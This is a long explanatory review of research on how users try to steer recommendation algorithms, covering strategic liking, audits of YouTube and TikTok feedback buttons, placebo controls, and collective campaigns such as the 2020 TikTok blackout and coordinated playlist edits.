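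The results for listening time were weak. People who use listening time to signal their preferences should stay with some songs and leave others quickly, so their times should vary more. Times did vary somewhat more among participants who thought listening time mattered, and somewhat less among those who thought likes mattered, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's discussion of its limitations calls the second difference significant, which contradicts its results. Participants who expected recommendations varied their listening times less than the others did. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already believed likes were the better way to influence an algorithm.

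The obvious objection is that participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, a problem known as experimenter demand. Someone who reads that the algorithm uses likes may press "like" just to be helpful. Cen and colleagues reply that participants who were promised recommendations got no hint from that promise about which actions counted, yet they changed several, including clicks, which the instructions never mentioned. They add that people who read about listening time rated fewer songs, although their instructions did not mention ratings. This second point is less convincing, because a participant focused on listening time might well forget the rating buttons.

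If people rate songs to improve their recommendations, information about ratings should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence that it did. Participants may have been acting from habit, since people who rate songs on Spotify may keep doing so even when nothing depends on it. Simple obedience would produce the same pattern. The experiment clearly shows that people respond differently to the same kind of music depending on what they believe about the algorithm, but it is less clear that they do so to get better recommendations.

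Participants' own accounts partly support the strategic explanation. In the survey afterwards, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. This answer was more common among people who had been given information about the algorithm, but it also came from some who had been given none and expected no recommendations. These last participants may just have got used to the player.

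The finding that nearly half act strategically outside the laboratory is also less firm than it looks. The researchers asked ChatGPT to classify the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47% as strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The standard deviation for the strategic share was 19 percentage points, which suggests the classifications varied considerably between sessions.

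One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". The system therefore records a like for a song the person could not stand.

### Why such data can both help and mislead

A false record can still produce a better feed. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), which introduced the model, shows this with a service that sorts its viewers into crude types. To use invented numbers, suppose that a service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and recognises only horror fans, comedy fans and people who watch anything. One viewer would enjoy eight of the horror films and four of the comedies.

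If this viewer clicks on everything they would enjoy, the service classifies them as someone who watches anything and recommends from all twenty films, of which they enjoy 12, or 60%. If they ignore the comedies, the service classifies them as a horror fan, and they enjoy 80% of what it recommends. Ignoring the comedies therefore gives the viewer a better feed and the service more clicks.

The problem appears when the service considers ending recommendations of films it has labelled toxic. Suppose these are the eight horror films the viewer enjoys and the six comedies they don't. The viewer has never clicked on any of the six remaining films, so the service predicts that they will stop clicking. In fact, they would start clicking on the four comedies they like, the service would reclassify them as a comedy fan, and they would enjoy everything it recommended. The service may therefore reject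 a change that would have suited both it and the viewer. If the viewer had clicked on everything they enjoyed, the service would have had a record of their interest in those comedies.

The paper also proves a general version of this result. When users are strategic, a service's forecast for a new algorithm can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one. Collecting more data under the old algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because users were responding to that algorithm. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

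A company might try to avoid the problem by using a signal that people don't think about, such as dwell time instead of likes. This works only until users find out and start to watch how they scroll, as the TikTok users who hurried past unwanted videos were already doing. The researchers instead propose an algorithm they call "trustworthy", which gives people no reason to act strategically and guarantees them some minimum benefit. They suggest that companies could move towards this by offering a choice of algorithms and ways to give feedback.

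### Minority tastes

Some people have more reason than others to hide what they like. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this as a signalling game, in which one side knows something that the other has to infer from its actions. The service first commits to a rule for turning viewing into recommendations. New users, who know the rule, then see a random mixture of videos and choose what to watch. The service applies the rule to what they watched to decide which kind of video to recommend from then on. Its goals are exactly the same as its users', so the outcome is not a result of greed.

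Their main example has two groups of users, a majority and a somewhat smaller minority, and three kinds of videos. Each group likes its own kind and dislikes the other group's, and both like mainstream videos. The service recommends majority videos to anyone who has watched majority or mainstream videos but no minority videos, and it recommends minority videos to everyone else.

In one example, a minority user would enjoy 90% of both mainstream and minority videos, and cares twice as much about later recommendations as about the first phase. In the model's units, watching the mainstream videos they enjoy is worth 0.30 during the first phase. But because users watch only a few videos in this phase, doing so carries a 19% chance that they will watch a mainstream video and no minority one. The service would then classify them as a majority user, and they would lose 1.8 later on. The expected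 loss is about 0.35, more than the 0.30 they gain, so they skip mainstream videos they would have enjoyed. Majority users can watch whatever they like, because mainstream viewing leads the service to recommend majority videos, which suits them.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch more minority videos than they enjoy. That doesn't follow from the rule in the example. The service already recognises anyone who skips everything else, so sitting through a dull video gains them nothing. Doing so could help under a rule that required people to have watched at least one minority video. Some people do report behaving this way. In the researchers' survey of 100 TikTok users in the United States, nearly 60% said they did something to shape their feeds, and one took care to finish videos in the "correct" category even when they weren't interested.

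In the example, the minority's viewing records show narrower tastes than its members really have. This affects the whole group, because the service infers a typical member's tastes from these exaggerated records. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the others just watched what they liked. A feed could come to stereotype a group this way without anyone intending it, though the model cannot show whether this explains the stereotyped feeds that Latinx and Black TikTok users have described.

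One proposed remedy is for the service to promise that mainstream viewing will not affect recommendations. Minority users could then watch mainstream videos freely, but the service would lose some of the evidence it uses to tell the groups apart. Users would also have to believe the promise. The model assumes that users know the service's rule, but real users rely on folk theories, so some may give up videos they enjoy to avoid a penalty that doesn't exist.

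### Watching more than one wants

Strategic users give up something they would enjoy now for a better feed later. People also do the opposite and watch things they later regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to eating potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly the whole bowl, and the host assumes the guest wants more and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

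In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the person goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a judgement about people that the model doesn't test. They calculate the average visit as follows:

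videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Here *q* is the chance, after each video, that the person still wants more, and *p* is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive side. A video is worth *v* while the person still wants to watch and nothing afterwards, and *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. In both formulas, the first part covers the videos the person wanted to watch, and the second covers those they watched after they wanted to stop.

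Two hypothetical feeds show why this matters. In both, watching a video is worth 2 to a person while they want to watch it, and spending that time elsewhere is worth 1.

| | Feed A (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | Feed B (*q* = 0.83, *p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the person wanted | 10 | 6 |
| Videos watched after that | 0 | 4 |
| Length of visit | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit to the person | 10 × (2 − 1) = 10 | 6 × (2 − 1) − 4 × 1 = 2 |

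A company that measures only the length of visits cannot tell these feeds apart. If it makes Feed B harder to put down, visits grow from 10 videos towards 12 while the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, the person is better off never opening the app, and the company loses someone who had looked like one of its most satisfied users. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make people happy, but it still fails because it treats longer visits as a sign of happiness.

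Strategic behaviour and inconsistent preferences both distort the record, but only strategic behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm. A viewer who strategically skips the cat video appears less interested than they are, while one who impulsively keeps watching appears more interested. The two can occur together, as when someone skips a guilty pleasure because they know they would watch every similar video the system offered.

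Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies check their data by asking people how they feel about a visit. If satisfaction rises with visit length, longer visits are probably a good sign. If it rises and then falls, people probably value the material but find it hard to stop. A company could also ask how long people had meant to stay. But it shouldn't simply try to minimize regret, because people who quit the app have no new visits to regret.

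### Asking people which posts they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

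Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only slightly higher overall than those in the date-ordered set, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the date-ordered set. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with date order.

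The engagement ranking also chose tweets that participants judged to be angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to their political opponents or their own side (by 0.24). The invented formula at the start similarly favoured the quarrelsome video.

Impulsive reactions may be one reason for the gap. People may reply to an infuriating tweet and then, when asked in a calmer moment, say they don't want more like it. Strategic behaviour or a wish to give respectable answers could also contribute. Milli and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They caution that the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and that the date-ordered tweets were not a neutral standard, because the ranking had probably influenced which accounts people followed.

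The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. People who ask for what they want may therefore get a feed that is more pleasant but also more one-sided. The study can't show whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, because each feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

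Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect standard for judging behaviour, but they provide information that behaviour lacks. Records of past behaviour can predict very well what people will do next, as long as the algorithm and people's beliefs about it stay the same. But these records are a poor guide to whether people are glad they did it, and to how they would behave if the feed worked differently.

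Even a controlled comparison of two algorithms can mislead. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new algorithm and finds that people click "like" more often. The company would normally conclude that people prefer the new recommendations, but people may like them less and be clicking more often to get better ones. Some likes may also be meant to influence what other people see. Of the 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 had interacted with something, or avoided it, for that reason.

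To find out which explanation is right, a company has to ask people or give them a way to say what they want. Milli and colleagues note that real services rarely have such statements, and that the few they get come from surveys and buttons such as "Do not recommend".

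## Whether "Not interested" and other controls work

Users disagree about whether the buttons for rejecting recommendations do anything. Asking more users would not settle the question, because someone who presses "Not interested" on a wedding video never sees the feed they would have had otherwise. To measure the button's effect, researchers need to compare the feed of someone who pressed it with the feed of a similar person, or an identical account, that did not. Three audits have done this on YouTube and TikTok, and their estimates of how much unwanted material "Not interested" removes range from 11% to 88%.

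### Volunteers with an extra button

In *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls. Volunteers installed an extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups. For five groups, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. In four of these, clicking the button sent YouTube one of its own signals, a different one for each group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth, the button did nothing. The sixth group didn't get the button.

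Mozilla's *Quantitative study* had 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022, but only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, averaging about five each. The researchers paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a "bad recommendation" if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged more than 44,000 pairs by hand, and software trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs.

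"Don't recommend channel" worked best, preventing 43% of bad recommendations compared with the button that did nothing. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla's summary gives these figures only for "high-risk" pairs that the assistants had judged. Similar videos are much rarer among recommendations as a whole, at about 2.3% for people whose button did nothing, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*.

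If the buttons work equally well on ordinary recommendations, a person who rejects a video and then gets 1,000 recommendations would see about 23 similar ones with no working button. Pressing "Not interested" would reduce that to about 20, a difference few people could notice without counting, and pressing "Don't recommend channel" would reduce it to about 13.

YouTube rejected the study. A spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told the New York Times that it ignored how YouTube's systems work. She added that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since this could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. The objection is partly fair. Mozilla concedes that pressing a button once perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic for good, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified some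 of the recommendations.

The complaint about YouTube's systems carries less weight. Because chance decided who got which button, the comparison between groups measures the effect of each signal, however the system works inside. Nor does the point about topics explain what happened with channels. Among people whose button did nothing, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" cut this to about 0.1%, when its name suggests zero. (Mozilla couldn't rule out that some of these people had gone back to the channel themselves.)

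Tubefilter (2022) raises two other caveats: the volunteers chose to install the extension, so they may not be typical, and Firefox competes with Chrome, the browser made by YouTube's owner, Google. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but people annoyed enough to install such an extension may have feeds that are unusually hard to change.

### Forty presses in a row

Mozilla's volunteers could still press YouTube's own buttons or keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, and either could make the differences between the groups harder to detect. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers avoid this problem by running artificial accounts that take only scripted actions and recording what the service shows each account.

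In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) ran 140 artificial accounts on YouTube in August 2022, 139 of which completed the test. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to half an hour each, on one of four subjects: the alt-right, the American political left, the political right, or antitheism (active criticism of religion by atheists). Each account then tried 40 times to get rid of its subject, using a single method throughout. Some accounts pressed a button on unwanted recommendations. Others disliked videos they had already watched, deleted such videos from their watch history, or watched neutral news instead. A comparison group only refreshed the page.

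Watching the videos increased the subject's share of homepage recommendations, but that share stayed below half. Antitheism rose from 11% of the top ten recommendations to 37%, and the alt-right from 2% to 20%.

"Not interested" then removed 88% of these recommendations on average. In the accounts that used it, antitheism fell from 42% of the homepage to 2%, and the alt-right from 18% to zero. The political left was harder to remove, falling from 28% to 10%. Each of these percentages is based on only 50 recommendations, ten for each of five accounts, so the 88% is approximate. The reduction was still statistically significant for all four subjects. In the accounts that only refreshed the page, the share did not fall for any of the four.

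"Don't recommend channel" also significantly reduced recommendations on every subject, by 49% on average. It removed nearly everything from the rejected channels, but other channels on the same subject remained. One of Vera and Ghosh's TikTok users had the same problem with blocking.

No method significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues always collected these beside the same video, which was about the unwanted subject, and they suspect that YouTube chooses them mainly based on what is playing. In an earlier audit that they discuss, the recommendations beside a video did change, but its researchers had switched from a video promoting a conspiracy theory to one debunking it. Someone who clears a subject from the homepage and then opens a video about it should therefore expect more videos about it in the sidebar. Mozilla found a similar pattern among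 real users, for whom the buttons worked slightly better on the homepage than in the sidebar.

### Which buttons people know and trust

A button can help only people who know about it. Liu and colleagues also recruited 300 American adults who had used YouTube and showed them screenshots of four controls. They dropped the 26 people who failed attention checks and weighted the remaining answers to match the age and gender of adult YouTube users in the United States. About 44% had not known that "Not interested" existed. The table shows the survey results alongside those of both YouTube audits.

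| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it on unwanted videos | Rating out of 5 | Removed from homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 | 88% | 11% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 | 49% | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 | 77% | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 | 45% | 12% |

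(The figures for use cover people who knew the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from those among them who had tried it. The 45% is for disliking videos the account had already watched. Disliking newly recommended ones removed 30%.)

Nearly everyone knew about "Dislike", but those who had tried it on unwanted recommendations did not think it worked well, and both audits suggest they were right. Liu and colleagues point out that users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which contradicts the team's own audit. But "Don't recommend channel" also came first in Mozilla's experiment, so users may have accurately described what happens when people press these buttons occasionally. Users can also check more easily whether a channel has disappeared than whether a subject appears less often.

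The two audits nearly agree about "Don't recommend channel" but differ widely on "Not interested". The number of presses may well explain the difference. Rejecting a channel specifies what to remove, so one press can have most of the effect, but the system may need many presses of "Not interested" to identify the unwanted subject. Liu and colleagues could press it up to 40 times per account on a single subject, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months, possibly on five different subjects.

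The artificial accounts had also watched little except those 40 videos, so the presses had much less viewing history to outweigh than they would in an account used for years. Neither audit varied the number of presses or the length of the history, so both explanations are untested, but they fit the repeated pressing that Li and colleagues' participants described.

Companies could easily make feedback buttons quicker to use. YouTube's controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, and Mozilla's extension took one. Volunteers who had the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who didn't. That difference was not statistically significant, because people varied so much in how often they gave feedback. When Mozilla left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.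 Volunteers with the extra button did not watch less than those without it.

### Copying an account

Two artificial accounts running the same script can still end up with different feeds, because TikTok's feed is partly random and each account reacts to what it is shown. Kaplan and colleagues developed a method they call cloning to start several accounts from exactly the same history and then treat them differently.

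The TikTok app reports to the company's servers which videos a person watches and for how long. Kaplan and colleagues recorded these reports from one account, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them again. This made the new account a clone, with the old one's viewing history from the main feed but not its searches. To check that the method worked, the researchers fetched the next 200 videos for an account used to watch cooking videos, for four clones of it, and for three accounts with no history. The original and its clones got similar amounts of cooking, and considerably more than the accounts with no history.

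The researchers first tried the method on an account that had shown an interest in cooking. Two clones went on watching cooking videos, two skipped them within two seconds, and two marked them "Not interested". Each pair saw 400 videos in total:

- Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching it.
- It made up 16% for the accounts that skipped it.
- It made up 4.75% for the accounts that marked it "Not interested".

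The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in accounts that had never shown any interest in cooking. These accounts were scripted to watch each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button seems to have outweighed the watching. An AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, decided which videos were about cooking. In a check against human judges, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true shares were probably somewhat higher in all three cases.

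Kaplan and colleagues then did fifteen longer runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in ten runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. The quick swipe that many TikTok users rely on therefore does work, but usually less well than "Not interested".

### When a rejected topic comes back

In the last stage of each run, some clones kept rejecting the topic while others went back to watching every video about it that appeared. The researchers call it a relapse if, across 200 videos, an account that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than its twin that kept rejecting it.

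| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All runs | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Sports betting came back least often. Fitness videos were just as rare in an ordinary feed (about 1.5%) but came back more often, so rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. With five runs per topic, it could be chance.

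A relapse isn't necessarily a failure. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may want them, and a feed that didn't respond to that would be as annoying as one that didn't respond to "Not interested". These accounts watched everything on the topic that they were offered, which is good evidence of interest. They were also compared with an account that was still rejecting the topic, so a relapse doesn't mean that the topic returned to its original level. The more surprising result is therefore that ten of the fifteen accounts that had used "Not interested" did not relapse.

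The argument works less well for sports betting. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may press "Not interested" because they expect to be tempted later. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reflective side presses the button and the impulsive side watches the video, so a recommender that treats the watching as a change of mind acts on the wrong one. Even one relapse in five is too many for this person. Viewing data alone can't distinguish a relapse from a change of mind, but a service could ask people whether they mean "less of this for now" or "never again".

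The audit also doesn't show whether watching one or two videos is enough to start an unstoppable flow, as the young people with experience of eating disorders believed. Testing this would require accounts that watch one or two videos on a topic and then go back to rejecting it.

### Why a working button can seem useless

Mozilla also asked people what had happened when they tried to control their recommendations. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% had noticed no change, 23% had mixed results, and 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped. Every button had some effect in Mozilla's own experiment, which doesn't quite support the claim in its summary that the people who saw no change were right. More likely, most of the effects were too small for one person to see.

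People may also notice a rejected video that comes back more than the many that don't. In December 2021, one volunteer used the extension to remove "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their watch history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similar titles, and eventually the cookie dough video itself. Another person complained that their feedback didn't affect the algorithm for long. But when Mozilla compared recommendations from the first week with those from more than a month later, the buttons' effect had not significantly faded, and videos similar to rejected ones had generally become rarer.

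What people do between presses also matters. Kaplan and colleagues' artificial accounts kept rejecting a single topic. Real users forget, click out of curiosity, and like or share videos for other reasons, any of which might weaken the effect. But they can also find and watch something they prefer, which the artificial accounts could not do, and this might push the old topic out faster. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary users would get better or worse results than the audit did.

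A button's effect also depends on where people look for videos. Someone who picks videos from YouTube's homepage could see a subject almost vanish after pressing the button enough times, while someone who follows the recommendations beside each video might see no change. Their reports about the button could therefore conflict even if both were accurate.

### How quickly the findings expire

Both YouTube audits describe the service as it was in 2022. A company can change how much a button counts at any time, as X has repeatedly done with its penalty for "not interested".

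Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, examined how well such findings last. In January and February 2025 they repeated parts of two earlier sock-puppet audits, the older of which was more than three years old. In the earlier audits, following a creator had the most influence on the feed, while watching and liking had roughly equal influence. In 2025 watching had the most influence. The earlier audits had also found that watching more than three-quarters of a video added little, but in 2025 watching a video four times had a strong effect. The average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically, judged by hashtags, fell from 35% to 10%.

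TikTok may not have changed as much as these results suggest. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data under European privacy law and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected. The recommender may therefore never have received the follows that seemed to have little effect. The earlier work also had problems, including accounts that watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

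The choice of measure also affected the results. Under a strict comparison of hashtags, feeds from different countries had about a tenth as much in common as feeds within the United States. Under a looser comparison, feeds from different countries had around 65% in common, and feeds within the United States had 80% to 90%.

When an audit's result differs from earlier ones, the recommender, the videos on the service, or the auditors' method may have changed. To tell which, someone would have to repeat the same test regularly, and few people have the resources to do that. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on their audit. The published code for one of the earlier audits was incomplete, the code for the other had disappeared, and TikTok banned 20 of the new accounts during or after the test. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, which avoids the problem of missing actions,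 but they stress that they studied the algorithm at a single point in time.

### Feeling in control

*The Illusion of Control* (2018), by Vaccaro and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that people who feel in control of their feeds actually are. The researchers gave people a Twitter feed with controls whose effects were hard to check, including a slider that was supposed to set how popular the tweets would be. The controls worked for some people and rearranged the feed at random for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The researchers compare the random controls to placebos.

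People also tended to blame themselves when a control did not do what they expected, even when the control was random. This could hide a broken control from both the company and its users, since people who think they misused a slider have little reason to complain.

The placebo effect is probably small. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the experiment in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) with 762 people from a random sample of American adults. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with a working slider, a placebo slider or no slider. The placebo slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users gave the same result.

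Hsu and colleagues also tested whether people might be more satisfied because they enjoy clicking on things, like having a control even if they never touch it, or prefer a random feed because it is more surprising. The results supported none of these explanations. Only people who used the slider became more satisfied, which would fit with them expecting it to improve the feed and then seeing what they expected.

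Even without a large placebo effect, the feeling of control would be weak evidence that the controls work, because people seldom have anything to compare their feed with. If someone presses "Not interested" and sees fewer wedding videos the next week, the cause may be the button or the end of the wedding season. People can also miss an effect. Some in Mozilla's survey noticed nothing, although the buttons probably had a small effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, in everyday use, the controls services already offered made little difference to satisfaction. People often improvised instead, for instance by scrolling quickly, which was much less effective than the button in Kaplan and colleagues' cooking test.

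A company could test whether its own buttons work by using Mozilla's method of giving a random group a button that does nothing and counting what they are shown. This would deceive users, which Hsu and colleagues think is rarely justified in social media controls. Mozilla's volunteers had at least agreed to be in an experiment.

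## How groups of users try to change what is recommended

A single like is a noticeable part of the data a recommender has about the person who gave it. It changes almost nothing for anyone else, because the system uses millions of entries to predict other people's tastes.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people who watch a cooking channel also watch a little-known pottery channel. If one more cooking viewer starts watching the pottery channel, the overlap rises from 2% to 2.01%. If 300 more agree to start together, the overlap rises to 5%, and the system may begin recommending the pottery channel to cooking fans who have never heard of the plan.

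### The TikTok blackout of May 2020

On 7 May 2020 Lex Scott, the founder of Black Lives Matter Utah, posted a TikTok video calling for a protest on 19 May, Malcolm X's birthday. Scott believed that TikTok was silencing Black creators. KVIA's *TikTokers stand in solidarity with black creators to protest censorship*, a CNN report, says the organisers asked other users to change their profile picture to a raised black fist, follow at least one new Black creator, unfollow someone who did not support the movement, and post no videos that day. Participants liked only posts by Black users and left the comment #BlackVoicesHeard.

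Thousands of accounts had changed their pictures by that morning, and the hashtag had reached 6 million views. Many people said that their feeds now consisted almost entirely of Black creators, and one wrote that "it's actually working". But following and liking Black creators for a day would probably change a person's own feed even if nobody else joined in. Black creators also made up more of the new material because many other users posted nothing. The press reports include no comparison of non-participants' feeds before and after 19 May, which would be needed to tell whether the campaign reached outsiders.

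Any effect may also have been short-lived. *These TikTok Creators Say They’re Still Being Suppressed* (McCluskey, 2020) quotes Emily Barbour, a creator who gained about 65,000 followers that week and then found that "the very next day nobody was seeing any of my posts". Barbour suspected a shadowban, a hidden reduction in reach, which TikTok said it "unequivocally" does not use. Her views could also have fallen because the participants went back to their usual habits.

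TikTok apologised to its Black users on 1 June and promised to support them better, but it is impossible to tell how much the blackout contributed, because the company was also under other pressure. George Floyd's murder on 25 May had set off protests across the United States, and a fault had disrupted the view counts shown for #BlackLivesMatter. By 4 June that hashtag had more than 4.9 billion views, according to CNN (2020).

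### How large a group has to be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general theory of the subject. In its model, a company trains a system on everyone's data, and some people, called the collective, alter their own data according to a shared plan. The collective's critical mass is the smallest share of the population it needs to achieve a given rate of success.

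A collective can teach a system to connect a feature with a label the collective chooses. The share of the data it needs to contribute depends mainly on how rare the feature is in everyone else's data. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 résumés contain an unusual dash. If 50 more people add the dash and label their résumés "software developer", they make up 0.5% of the total but 50 of the 60 résumés with the dash. A system that learns from those 60 will connect the dash with software developers. Hardt and colleagues prove that even a collective contributing a vanishingly small share of the data can succeed if the feature is rare enough.

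Researchers tested whether a group of users could control a model's predictions by changing some of its training data. They used nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés and trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with skills. When the group inserted a small dash every twenty words and also changed the labels, it reliably controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, and it could not reliably control the model's top choice.

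Social media users have no equivalent of the dash inserted in the résumés. A like given to help a stranger leaves the same record as a fan's like, and it is only one of many pieces of data the system has about that video. The résumé result therefore doesn't show that 0.5% of TikTok's users could change its feed, but it does suggest that a small group should act where the system has little other data.

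### One song in many playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) applied this idea to music. They imagined fans who each add the same new song to one of their playlists and change nothing else. They tested this with a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers. The model continues a playlist with songs that tend to follow the ones already in it. They trained it on a million playlists made by American Spotify users between 2010 and 2017.

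The fans' best position for the song was straight after the rarest song in each playlist, because the model had little other evidence about what should follow a rare song. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured success by *amplification*, the share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans changed.

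| Where fans put the song | 0.02% of playlists (about 200) | 0.1% (about 1,000) | 0.2% (about 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| After the rarest song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

Amplification reached 25 in the best cases, some with as few as 60 playlists. The model then recommended the song up to 40 times as often as an average song equally common in the training data. But small groups still reached only a small share of other playlists. By the table's figures, 200 coordinated playlists would get the song recommended for about 0.5% of other playlists, and 2,000 would get it recommended for about 2%. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular songs. With 2% of all playlists, this gave an amplification of about 10, enough to reach roughly a fifth of the others.

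The fans need to know which songs are rare, but Spotify doesn't give them its training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner instead collected the play counts that Spotify shows in a web browser. Although these counts were at least seven years newer than the playlists, a collective with 1% of playlists kept over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information.

The fans' effort did little harm. The song rarely displaced one that suited the listener, no particular artist lost much, and the fans' own recommendations got no worse. But this was a simulation in which the fans followed their instructions perfectly and the company did nothing in response.

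### Helping people with unusual tastes

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, by Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, examines when a majority can improve the feeds of a minority. It models a game between a recommender and its users, most of whom like popular items while a few like niche ones. Each user gives every item a rating, which represents all their engagement with it and which they can misreport. In the strategy the paper studies, some majority users rate a niche item above zero although it doesn't interest them.

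The recommender is meant to show each person their favourite item. It can't test every item on every person, so it learns only the stronger patterns in the ratings. The paper measures a pattern's strength by its singular value, a quantity from matrix algebra. When a group of people all give one item a rating of 1 and nothing else overlaps, the singular value is the square root of the group's size.

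Suppose 400 readers fall into four groups of 100, each with its own favourite bestseller, and four more readers like only one obscure novel. Each bestseller has a strength of 10 and the novel has a strength of 2. If the recommender misses anything with a strength of 5 or less, it will recommend a bestseller to the four readers that they don't want.

Now 20 people from each group, 80 in all, rate the novel at 0.9. The strength of the weakest pattern in the data rises to about 6.7, so the recommender learns every pattern. It recommends the novel to the four readers and still recommends bestsellers to the 80, who rated those higher.

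If the 80 all came from one group, the plan would fail. The recommender would link the novel mostly to fans of one bestseller, and what sets the four readers apart would have a strength of only about 3.3.

The paper's main theorem gives general conditions under which a niche item's fans get what they want and nobody is worse off. The recommender's limit must let it learn the majority's tastes but not the minority's. The collective must be large enough, and its ratings high enough, to lift the niche item over that limit. Those ratings must stay below what any majority user gives their own favourite, and members' other tastes must not be too concentrated on the same popular items. Even then, minority users who like other niche items gain nothing. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a campaign that doesn't meet them might still work.

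The theorem assumes that the two groups' tastes don't overlap and that the niche item's fans like nothing else, though the paper also proves a version with looser assumptions. The model measures only how much people like their final recommendation, so it ignores the time that 80 people waste on a novel they don't care for.

The time a collective spends on extra ratings benefits the company. If the service earns money from engagement, those ratings bring in income, even when members think of them as a protest. The company also gains if it measures success by how well its recommendations suit people.

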